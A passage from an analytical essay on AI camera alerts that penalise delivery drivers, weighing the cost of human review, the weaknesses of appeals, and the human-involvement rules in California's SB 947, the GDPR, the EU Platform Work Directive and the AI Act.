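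The weak point is that a false alert goes straight to the manager when both models are confident about it. A fleet that wants to rely on the engine should have people review a random sample of the clips it approves, without telling them which clips the engine approved, to measure how often it is confidently wrong. The fleet should also run seeded false alerts through the engine to find out which kinds of mistake it shares with the camera.

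## Which penalties need review, and whether appeals can replace it

Even a reviewer who catches most false alerts is useful only if the fleet can spare the time. Suppose a DSP runs 20 vans five days a week, and its cameras produce seven alerts per van per day, or 700 a week. Reviewing every alert would take about 6 hours a week at 30 seconds each, which is enough to play a ten-second clip twice. It would take about 23 hours at two minutes each, which leaves time to write down what happened and read the driver's explanation.

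*What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) reports that in 2025 Amazon expected extra funding to raise its contract drivers' average pay to nearly $23 an hour. If a reviewer costs the DSP $30 an hour including payroll taxes, the quick review costs about $175 a week and the slower review $700. The "fantastic" bonus that one owner described in 2021 was worth $3,000 a week at 20,000 packages, so full review would use between 6% and 23% of it. The DSP could afford that, but the expense is not trivial. Vice also quoted a complaint that the cameras create "a massive workload for delivery companies to review video".

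A small company could pay an outside service to review the clips. J. J. Keller's sponsored article in FreightWaves doesn't include the price of the company's reviews or the number of auditors it employs, so a DSP would need a quote to compare costs. The company recommends a trial of two to three months, which would at least show how many clips its auditors dismiss.

The reviewer doesn't need to watch all 700 clips, because most of them won't change what happens to any driver. At the DSP where any event cancelled a driver's incentive, one confirmed violation is enough, so the reviewer can skip that driver's other alerts. If 65% of alerts are true and every driver has a similar mix, the reviewer needs to watch about one and a half clips per driver to find a true one. For 25 drivers that is roughly 40 clips, which would take a little over an hour at two minutes each. Careful drivers, whom the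 review is meant to protect, would take longer because the reviewer would have to go through all their false alerts.

Leaving clips unreviewed adds to the legal risk of failing to act on alerts. Mark Schedler of J. J. Keller, which sells clip review services, told FreightWaves that a plaintiff's lawyer will subpoena anything the carrier should have reviewed.

### A test for when review pays

Whether an alert is worth checking depends mostly on what the driver stands to lose. Review of an alert pays when

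(1 − p) · d · H > c + p · w · B

The left side is the average harm that checking one alert prevents, where p is precision, d is the share of false alerts the reviewer catches, and H is the harm of a wrongful penalty. On the right, c is the cost of checking one alert, w is the share of true alerts the reviewer wrongly clears, and B is the loss from clearing a true alert, such as weaker deterrence.

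Every number in this example is an assumption. The reviewer catches 75% of false alerts and wrongly clears 5% of true ones, like the best reviewer in the earlier example. The other assumptions depend on the penalty:

| Penalty | Harm if wrong (H) | Loss if wrongly cleared (B) | Cost of review (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching message, off the record | $2 | $2 | $1 (two minutes) |
| Lost bonus | $200 | $50 | $1 (two minutes) |
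| Dismissal | $18,000 (about 20 weeks' pay) | $1,000 | $30 (one hour) |

The next table applies the test at two levels of precision: 65%, as in the invented fleet, and 99%.

| Penalty | Precision | Harm prevented per alert | Total cost per alert | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching message | 65% | $0.53 | $1.07 | No |
| Coaching message | 99% | $0.02 | $1.10 | No |
| Lost bonus | 65% | $52.50 | $2.63 | Yes |
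| Lost bonus | 99% | $1.50 | $3.48 | No |
| Dismissal | 65% | $4,725 | $62.50 | Yes |
| Dismissal | 99% | $135 | $79.50 | Yes |

For the bonus, checking every alert stops being worthwhile above a precision of about 98%. If Netradyne's figure of about 99% is precision, checking every bonus alert might not be worthwhile. With a camera that accurate, the reviewer's mistakes also cost more than the reviewer's time. About $2.48 of the $3.48 cost comes from violations the reviewer wrongly dismisses.

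In the invented fleet, checking a bonus alert is worth the cost unless B, the cost of letting off a driver who texts, exceeds about $1,600. Supporters of automatic consequences might object that B is far more than $50, but this hardly matters at such a high threshold. At 99% precision, the threshold falls to about $10, so the argument over deterrence is important mainly for accurate cameras.

In the invented fleet, a 30-second check would cost 25 cents and would be worth its cost even when the penalty is only a coaching message, provided the reviewer still caught 75% of the false alerts. That is doubtful, because time pressure makes reviewers less accurate.

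The test includes the harm to the driver, which a DSP may not count. A company that wrongly withholds a $200 bonus keeps the $200, so if it considers only its own costs, it will check too few alerts. H may include more than lost pay. Streetsblog New York City's *‘Really Precarious’* (2026) describes a New York City report which argues that fear of losing access to an app makes app-based delivery workers rush and take safety risks. If van drivers who fear a false alert react similarly, some of the harm falls on other road users.

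A supporter of the just-cause standard would reject part of this reasoning. At 99.9% precision, even dismissal fails the test for requiring review, because the harm prevented drops to $13.50 per alert. But an arbitrator applying that standard would still want to know whether anyone had investigated what the driver did.

### Scores that add up to a dismissal

The test can go badly wrong when a penalty depends on many alerts. Suppose a company dismisses drivers who get 12 phone alerts within a year, and its camera gives one false alert a month to a driver who never touches a phone. The driver would be dismissed after a year. Each alert on its own would lead only to a coaching message and wouldn't seem worth a dollar to check, but the 12 together would cause $18,000 of harm, or $1,500 each.

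Some real systems add up alerts. Arbetet reported that UPS drivers in Sweden collect points until the company classes them as unsafe. In Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, Rosenblum writes that some drivers report receiving AI-generated termination messages. Rosenblum gives no details of these cases, so it isn't clear whether alerts led to the dismissals or whether anyone had checked them.

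Australia's Fair Work Commission dealt with a similar build-up in 2026, though from rider complaints rather than camera alerts. According to ACS's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*, riders had accused an Uber driver of using his phone, speeding and tailgating, among other things. He denied each complaint, and Uber told him each time that the matter was resolved. After more serious allegations, including one of touching a passenger, Uber sent him a notice citing past reports of discrimination and removed him two weeks later.

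Commissioner Oanh Thi Tran found the notices too vague to justify removing the driver and the investigation inadequate. Tran added that a driver given only a general description of a complaint can hardly find the dashcam video that might answer it. The Commission ordered Uber to reinstate him. The ruling doesn't show that he was innocent, and ACS reports concern that the new protections let drivers accused of serious misconduct back onto the platform. A company that wants to count old incidents against a driver has to be able to prove them, which is much easier to do when they happen.

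A fleet could check each alert as it comes in, or wait until a driver reaches the limit and then check all of that driver's alerts. Waiting takes much less review time because few drivers will ever reach the limit, and checking twelve clips at two minutes each takes 24 minutes. Reviewing the alerts together also lets the reviewer see whether several came from the same place or the same misread object.

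But by then most of the video may be gone. Under Netradyne's *Customer Data Retention Policy*, customers can watch an uploaded clip until three months after the end of the month in which the camera recorded it. Driver histories and statistics stay available for a year. A clip from July 15 disappears at the end of October, while the alert remains in the driver's history until the end of the following July. The policy allows other terms, and Amazon may have agreed to some.

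With one alert a month, the reviewer would find video for only the last three or four of the 12 alerts. The footage from before and after each alert is lost sooner, after at most 200 hours of driving, unless someone uploads it. A van driven 40 hours a week reaches that limit in five weeks.

The simplest remedy is to stop counting an alert once its clip is deleted. A fleet that wants to count alerts for longer could keep the clips for longer. Samsara lets customers choose a retention period of, for example, 28 days or four years. But drivers who dislike the cameras may not want their clips kept for four years.

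Checking each rare, serious alert immediately takes little time. Amazon's 2021 limit for a "fantastic" rating was about five distraction events per 100 trips. A DSP at that limit with 100 trips a week would have five clips to watch, which would take ten minutes. The same DSP might have dozens of stop sign alerts, which it could leave unchecked as long as they never counted towards a dismissal.

The Canadian haulier Enviro-Eze Transport avoids the problem by leaving unchecked alerts out of the score. J. J. Keller's review service sends out the drivers' report cards, which contain only "real numbers from real videos that have been watched by real people", operations manager Jeff Rooyakkers told FreightWaves. Rooyakkers guarantees that every clip behind a score is accurate. No reviewer can promise that, but a driver who doubts a score can go through the clips with him.

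### Amazon's appeal process

If appeals worked well, a company could skip confirmation and review only the alerts that drivers contest. In 2021, according to Vice, DSPs could dispute an event through an automated portal, and Amazon said its employees reviewed every appeal.

But Amazon's spokesperson told Threatpost that a disagreement over whether an event was legitimate was ultimately between the DSP and the driver. Both statements could be true if Amazon reviewed only what DSPs chose to send. In that case, a driver would have had to persuade a manager before anyone at Amazon looked at the clip.

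Amazon now describes a more open process. It told Eidelson in 2026 that "DSPs and drivers can dispute any items" they consider inaccurate. Netradyne offers a feature that lets drivers dispute an alert in its app and notifies the safety manager. The feature makes it easier to complain, but the manager still has to open the clip and act on the dispute.

The drivers who spoke to Vice in 2021 mostly thought appeals were hopeless. One said the DSP would email Amazon, copying the driver, to ask for the photos of an event, and that Amazon didn't respond. More recently, drivers told Eidelson that the cameras still flag them unfairly when they yawn, when they drink water, or when their breasts hide the seat belt.

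An appeal might not help with all of these alerts. If Amazon's rule prohibits drinking at the wheel, a reviewer would uphold the alert. If a seat belt is hidden, the reviewer may see no more of it than the software did, so the driver would need other evidence, such as footage from a moment earlier of the driver buckling it.

Drivers may be able to save some evidence themselves. Amazon's *Camera Technology Notice* says that, where the feature is available, a driver can tell the camera to record and upload footage to document a safety concern. A driver who has just been cut off could use it before any dispute over the alert begins. The notice also permits Amazon to view footage of the cab to check whether alerts are accurate, so Amazon's privacy rules don't prevent it from reviewing a contested alert.

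Deadlines also limit how useful appeals are. Lytx's *VEDR KI Disputes* sets out the rules for contractors that use Lytx cameras for FedEx. A contractor has seven days after downloading an event to ask Lytx to remove a behaviour from it, and 30 days to dispute a compliance result with FedEx, which replies within 14 days. Seven days is enough for a manager who watches clips every morning, but a driver who learns about the event from a monthly score may already have missed the deadline.

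Even a successful challenge can come too late to prevent lost pay. Deion Steppes, a former driver for the DSP Battle-Tested Strategies, testified that Amazon took him off the road because he hadn't completed a five-minute training video. According to Eidelson, he struggled for days to log in and watch it, then went weeks without pay while he waited for Amazon to reactivate him. His case didn't involve a camera, but a driver suspended over a false alert could face the same unpaid wait.

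### How many wrongly penalised workers appeal and win

Amazon hasn't said how many camera events drivers and DSPs appeal or how many it overturns. The nearest evidence concerns deactivation, the platforms' term for closing or suspending an app-based driver's account.

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a survey of 127 people in Texas who worked for ride-hailing, food delivery or grocery apps. Workers hired in three cities recruited others in person and on social media between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty of the 127 said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate.

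The figure is worrying, but it doesn't mean that half of deactivations are mistakes, because the sample is small and, as Human Rights Watch says, not representative. Recruiters looked for people at restaurants, supermarkets and other places where drivers wait for work. Reinstated workers were more likely to be there than those who had permanently lost their accounts, so the survey probably overstates the share who were cleared. It could also miss mistakes that nobody corrected.

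The survey is more useful on why people don't appeal. A third of the deactivated workers said they received no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal. Sandra C., who delivered groceries for Shipt in Austin, got an email saying that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed that one of more than 60 deliveries was late. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before the company reinstated her. She estimated she lost hundreds of dollars that week.

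Shipt's records might list Sandra C. as having accepted the original finding, even though she was right and had decided that arguing wasn't worth it.

In Chicago, by contrast, platforms reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed, according to city data cited in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026). This could mean that nearly all the removals were justified, that drivers rarely appeal, or that the companies rarely reverse their decisions. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the last two. Uber reinstated several drivers after they asked the television station's investigative team for help. It might have reinstated them anyway, but drivers should be able to get a fair hearing without a reporter's help.

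Drivers also say that evidence doesn't always help. The group Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it fails to provide the appeals process that California law requires. One driver, Mirwais Noory, said he tried unsuccessfully to show Uber dashcam video after it removed him over safety concerns, according to CalMatters' *Rideshare drivers sue Uber over being kicked off app* (2026). Others described reaching chatbots, then agents who read from a script.

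Devins Baker, who had given about 18,000 rides, said an automated message accused him of reckless driving. He believes a passenger complained because he braked hard to avoid a collision. CalMatters reports that he braked for a person running across the freeway, while the Los Angeles Times' *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers’ rights. Here’s how* (2026) describes a car merging recklessly, so video could help establish what happened. Uber denies the claims and says a real person evaluates every appeal.

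WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes another driver, Mr McDougall, who delivered for two apps until Uber Eats deactivated him. He worked overtime and still earned only 70% of his previous income. An Uber spokesperson claimed that 99% of appeals are resolved within three days, but McDougall waited several months to win his.

### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

A low number of appeals does not show that a company's cameras are accurate, because wrongly penalised drivers may not know about the alert or may not appeal. Suppose the invented fleet penalises drivers for all 278 of its monthly alerts, 98 of which are false. Half of the wrongly penalised drivers find out about the alert, a fifth of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. If no guilty driver appeals, the fleet gets about ten appeals and reverses about five penalties. It could truthfully report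 that 98% of its penalties stood, although 35% were wrong.

By contrast, the 50% success rate of appeals overstates the true error rate, because only innocent drivers bothered to appeal.

Drivers are also less likely to appeal when they expect to lose. If an appeal takes half an hour of unpaid time, worth $11.50 at $23 an hour, a driver with an even chance of recovering a $200 bonus should try. A driver with a 5% chance would recover only $10 on average, which is less than the time is worth. A company that rejects nearly every appeal will therefore soon receive fewer of them, and its figures will improve even though its process has deteriorated.

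Appeals also depend on drivers' memory. The patent document *Driver alerting and feedback* notes that drivers who review their alerts only at the end of a shift or week may not remember which ones were false. It proposes letting them mark a false alert soon after it happens, so that the company can delete or review it. This would produce more complaints than a formal appeal process, and they would probably be more accurate.

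A company could estimate how many errors appeals miss by reviewing the clips from a random sample of uncontested penalties. If 30% of those penalties turned out to be false, the small number of appeals would suggest that drivers had given up.

### Contesting an alert before the penalty

In the invented fleet, appeals corrected about 5% of the wrongful penalties, compared with 75% for the reviewer. Appeals could correct many more if drivers could dispute an alert before losing the money. A DSP could send drivers their clips each day, ask them to mark any they disputed, and have someone check those before calculating the weekly bonus. If drivers disputed 70 of the week's 700 alerts, the checks would take a little over two hours at two minutes each.

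A person would confirm only the alerts that drivers dispute, and the rest would lead to discipline automatically. This seems a fair compromise when the penalty is a lost bonus, if drivers see the clips promptly and can dispute one in a few seconds. The DSP would have to watch for drivers who dispute everything, but checking a sample of their clips would soon show whether their disputes were justified.

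Relying on appeals is less suitable for suspensions and dismissals. A driver who is afraid of the manager, reads little English or is off sick may not dispute an alert, so silence is poor evidence of guilt when a job is at stake. An hour of investigation costs $30 on the earlier assumptions, so the fleet saves little by waiting for the driver to ask for one.

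## What the law requires

From July 1, 2027, California employers must have a person check a camera alert before disciplining a driver mainly because of it. The rule comes from SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the first such law in the United States. European law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, but it often allows human review to come after the penalty.

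### California's No Robo Bosses Act

SB 947, now Chapter 859 of the state's 2026 statutes, covers software whose scores or classifications assist or replace a human decision. It probably covers software that produces rolling-stop alerts, which are classifications, or weekly driver tiers, which are scores.

An employer may never rely "solely" on such software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the software, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output for the decision. The words "incomplete" and "misleading" could help drivers whose alerts leave out context. For example, a reviewer could find a tailgating alert misleading if another car had just cut in front of the driver.

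The law doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that litigation will test the term. Once someone shows that the employer used the software to make a disciplinary decision, the burden shifts to the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. A DSP would find this hard to prove without a record of who watched the clip.

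When the employer tells the driver about the penalty, it must also provide a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so the review has to happen before the driver hears of the penalty. The employer does not have to ask for the driver's side of the story first, although an arbitrator applying a just-cause clause would usually expect it to.

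The driver can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of the data the software used, but this does not entitle them to see the clip. A DSP might comply by writing that the camera recorded the van passing a stop sign on a certain street at 8 mph, which would not help a driver who wants to show that a hedge hid the sign.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Employees can't sue for their own losses, such as lost wages or distress. According to National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* (2026), they may be able to sue for the penalty on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA). *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, lists reinstatement among the remedies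 available to the Commissioner.

A $500 penalty is small, but a check costs far less. If a two-minute review costs $1, as assumed earlier, skipping it saves money only if the chance of a penalty is below 0.2%. For a one-hour investigation before a dismissal, which would cost $30, the threshold is 6%. The actual chance could be lower than either figure, since officials would usually learn of a skipped check only if a driver complained.

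### How the bill changed

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025. It covered independent contractors as well as employees and required employers to tell workers about the software at least 30 days before using it (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In a message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" covering "even the most innocuous tools". HR Dive reported that he also suggested the state privacy agency's coming rules would deal with part of the problem.

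SB 947 dropped the advance notice but at first required a more thorough review than SB 7 had. Legislators weakened that review when they amended the bill on the Assembly floor on August 21, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB947*, 2026). The Senate gave its final approval ten days later.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 before the August amendment | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
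| Reviewer's task | Review the output and compile any other relevant information | Conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision from the software's own data or other information |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
| Access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Copy of the last 12 months, with the output and supporting evidence | Description of the data |

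The published versions of the bill show that the August amendment removed contractors. It replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout and deleted "deactivation" from the main provisions, though the word remains in the clause on the burden of proof, probably by oversight. Business groups had already objected to covering contractors in SB 7, as Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reported.

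The amendment also took away information a driver could have used to contest an alert. Under the earlier version, an employer answering a request for data had to name the software's vendor, disclose what the software had concluded and hand over any completed assessment of its effects, so a DSP driver could have learned exactly which alerts had counted. Under the final version, the employer can choose how to describe the data, as long as the description is meaningful and objective.

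### Whether watching the same clip is enough

Press reports suggest that a reviewer needs evidence beyond what the camera collected. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says the person must bring their own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* says a manager must have other evidence, such as performance reviews. CDF Labor Law states the rule correctly but concludes that a manager will need to go through evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews.

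The law allows a reviewer to corroborate the output of an automated decision system (ADS) with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other supporting information, such as evaluations and interviews. The word "or" makes either sufficient. A video clip is the first kind of evidence because the camera collected it and the camera's software used it to produce the alert. A supervisor who watches the clip and sees a van roll past a stop sign has therefore corroborated the alert.

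The August amendment strengthens this reading, because legislators deleted the "independent investigation" and added the software's own data as a permitted source. A driver's lawyer could still argue that corroboration ordinarily means support from a separate source, as it does in the UPS agreement. But a court would have difficulty reading that meaning into a law that expressly allows the same data.

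The reviewer must be human, so a second AI model doesn't meet the requirement. If a California fleet disciplined drivers mainly because of alerts checked only by Motive's validation engine, a person would need to check those alerts too.

Looking at the alert again should not be enough either, because the label "rolling stop" is the output the reviewer is supposed to corroborate. The requirement is harder to apply to scores. If a DSP cancels a shift because of a weekly score, a manager might claim to have corroborated the score by reading the list of alerts, which are the data behind it, without opening a clip. A court might reject this, since the law also defines an alert as an output of the software. The law doesn't settle the point, or specify how many alerts someone must check before dismissing a driver over 12 of them.

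The law also sets no standard for the reviewer. It doesn't require the reviewer to have training, enough time, or the authority to overrule Amazon's definition of a violation. A manager who glanced at each clip for three seconds could claim to have complied, and it would be hard to prove otherwise unless the employer logged how long each review took.

### Three California drivers

Suppose a DSP in Fresno takes away a driver's $200 bonus over one phone alert that nobody has checked. The driver would first have to show that this was a "disciplinary" decision, a term the law doesn't define. Earlier versions of the bill defined a broader category, "employment-related decision", that listed compensation and discipline separately. The DSP could cite this as a sign that legislators saw a bonus as pay. The driver would have a good reply if the DSP cancelled a promised bonus because of an alleged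 violation, since that punishes the driver for breaking a rule. The driver's argument would be weaker if the DSP's formula simply paid more for higher scores.

Amazon might also count as the driver's employer. The law covers a company that controls wages, hours or working conditions "directly or indirectly, or through an agent or any other person". That could include Amazon when it bars a particular driver from working for its contractors. It is less likely to include Amazon when it lowers the DSP's tier and pays it less, because that is a decision about a business.

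Even a successful case would not restore the bonus. Under PAGA, workers usually share 35% of the penalties, or $175 of a $500 penalty, and the state keeps the rest. The driver would have to hope that the DSP starts checking its alerts to avoid the risk of many such penalties.

A UPS driver who is fired has a better remedy under the union contract than under SB 947. The law exempts employers and workers under a collective agreement only if the agreement waives the law in "clear and unambiguous terms", sets wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The current UPS agreement dates from 2023, so it is very unlikely to contain an explicit waiver of a law passed three years later. The law and the agreement should therefore both apply from July 2027 until the agreement expires in 2028.

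The Teamsters' agreement with UPS already rules out discipline based on a road-facing camera. If UPS relied on GPS data instead, the law would let a manager corroborate the dismissal from the same data, but the agreement usually would not. The driver could also file a grievance seeking reinstatement and back pay. The law would add only the written notice and the description of the data. In 2028, UPS might ask the Teamsters for a waiver, and the union could demand stronger limits on monitoring in return.

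SB 947 does not protect Amazon Flex drivers, who work as independent contractors. National Law Review describes a "specific carveout for gig workers", and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that legislators removed their protections. The final text, however, has no separate exemption for gig workers and excludes them by covering only employees. This difference could matter in court because the law defines "employ" to include to "suffer, or permit" someone to work, a broad definition that California has long used in its wage rules. A Flex driver who proved that Amazon had misclassified them as a contractor would be covered, but that is a much larger case than a dispute over one deactivation.

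### Automated decisions under European privacy law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to contractors as well as employees. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

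A fleet that docks pay automatically would struggle to qualify for any of the three exceptions. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent to an employer. Few laws authorise companies to punish drivers by software, and automating the penalty is hardly necessary for the contract if a person could watch a ten-second clip first. If a court accepted that it was necessary, the company would only have to offer human review after the penalty.

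Article 22 also applies only if the penalty is serious enough. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court held that the ride-hailing company Ola's automated deductions from drivers for invalid trips came under Article 22 because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. A delivery driver could use this ruling to argue that a cancelled bonus is covered too, at least if the contract promised it, but a warning sound in the cab would not be.

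Companies can't always avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and another act on it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to.

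Amazon's scorecard divides the work in a similar way. If a European contractor cancelled shifts for nearly every driver whose score fell below a certain level, the company that calculated the score might be making an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and could not then blame the contractor for everything. The argument would fail if the contractor's managers regularly watched the clips and kept drivers on despite low scores, because in the SCHUFA case a low score led to refusal almost every time.

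In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had also given the drivers no chance to answer the accusation beforehand. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions but did not order it to reinstate the drivers.

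In a related ruling on the same day, the court held that Ola's drivers were entitled to information about the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles that the company used in automated decisions. A fleet's safety score is a similar profile, but the outcome of each case would depend on how the company used the score.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

In guidelines from 2018, European regulators asked for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They still treat a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. EDPS (2025), a paper by the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than "a merely procedural formality". It describes the moment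 before the output takes effect as the most important time for a person to intervene.

California's privacy agency has written one of the clearest tests of human involvement, in rules that businesses using software for important decisions must follow from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer fails any part of this test, the agency treats the decision as made without human involvement.

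A DSP manager might know how to read an alert and spend enough time on the clip, but lack the authority to remove the alert from Amazon's scorecard. The manager could be meaningfully involved in a written warning that the DSP issues, but not in the score. A Motive labeller can dismiss a false alert but has no say over the penalty. To satisfy these tests, a fleet may need to let one person both review the evidence and make the final decision.

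Regulators find it harder to tell whether a competent reviewer is actually checking. Britain's privacy regulator warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they assessed its output. The second condition is needed because even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with an accurate camera. A fleet could give better evidence by showing how many planted false alerts its reviewers caught and what they wrote about each clip.

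These standards are stricter than SB 947, which requires only that "a human" corroborate the decision. A three-second glance by a manager who cannot dismiss the alert might meet California's requirement, but probably not the standards applied in Amsterdam.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The company can't avoid this by getting the worker's consent or offering an appeal. The people who oversee the software must have training and the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

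For smaller penalties, the directive relies on explanation and appeal. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported. If the company refuses to pay for work or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. A courier who lost a bonus over a false alert could probably seek only this later review, unless the loss was large enough to count as equivalent to a suspension.

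The EU Platform Work Directive may not cover van drivers. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it applies to services that operate at least partly online, respond to customers' requests, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of the service, and use automated monitoring or decisions. This could include more than the usual app companies, and using an intermediary doesn't exempt a company. An app-based courier company clearly fits. A parcel company that employs its own drivers is more doubtful, and a contractor like a DSP falls in between. National laws and courts will have to settle this.

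Most of those national laws do not exist yet. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into their own law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). The Hungarian news site adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

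The European Commission can now take governments to court for adopting the directive late, but that won't help drivers soon. A directive generally doesn't give workers rights against a private company until their country adopts it. If software closes a Berlin courier's account this month, the courier can rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, but not yet on the directive's rule that a person must make that decision. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute calls the delays unsurprising but warns that some countries may use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

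### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or to decide on promotion and dismissal. A camera that scores drivers appears to fit this description. The rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page now gives the start date as December 2, 2027.

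Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require vendors to design systems that flag driver violations so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

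None of this requires a person to confirm each alert before a penalty. The same article generally forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, until two people have verified it, but lawmakers did not extend that protection to workplace scores. A fleet could comply with the AI Act by training its managers and sampling alerts, though the GDPR might still require a person to decide on each serious penalty.

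Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most software that infers workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. Detecting a driver's fatigue doesn't count as inferring an emotion. California will have a similar ban from January 2027 under another new law, AB 1883. National Law Review (2026) describes the scope of that law's safety exception as uncertain. A camera that reports drowsiness should be lawful under both laws, but one that rated a driver as "angry" and lowered their score for it would be risky.

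These rules all assume that the employer is legally allowed to use the camera. The Swedish privacy authority's decision against Securitas shows that a European employer can lose on that point before a regulator considers who reviewed the alerts.

### Rules elsewhere

California's privacy rules define human involvement but do not require it. They treat bonuses, suspensions and dismissals as significant decisions, and they protect contractors such as Amazon Flex drivers. A business that makes such a decision without human involvement must give notice beforehand and generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal for software it uses only to assign work or set pay, provided the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply mainly to larger businesses,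 so they would cover Amazon but usually not a DSP with 20 vans.

Seattle protects app-based workers better than California does. Its deactivation ordinance, in effect since January 2025, requires a company to investigate fairly before closing a worker's account. In most cases, the company must also give 14 days' notice. The worker can challenge the decision and see the records the company used to make it. The ordinance covers deactivation, so it would not help a courier who lost only a bonus.

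The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's general ban on significant decisions made by software alone. It lets companies make most such decisions if they inform the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which might include data from a camera that identifies drivers by their faces. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so merely having someone click "confirm" still doesn't exempt a British fleet from the safeguards.

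Australia's Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which took effect in February 2025, normally requires a company to warn a worker, give its reasons and consider the reply before making a final decision to remove the worker's access. The Fair Work Commission showed that it is willing to enforce this when it ordered Uber to reinstate a driver who had been given vague notices. Like Seattle's ordinance, the code does not cover a small cut in pay.

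A new treaty may spread human review after a decision, which is a weaker model than human confirmation beforehand. The United Nations' International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work in June 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), workers in countries that ratify it could request a written explanation of a serious automated decision and a review with "appropriate human involvement". Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* lists non-payment, suspension, deactivation and termination among the decisions open to review, and argues that the same risks exist outside platform work.

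The table shows when each law requires a person to review a penalty.

| Law | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Yes, for discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | No appeal required |
| California privacy rules | No | An appeal to a person is one way to comply |
| Seattle ordinance | Yes, for deactivation | Yes, if the worker challenges it |
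| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for suspension, termination or equivalent harm | Yes, on request |
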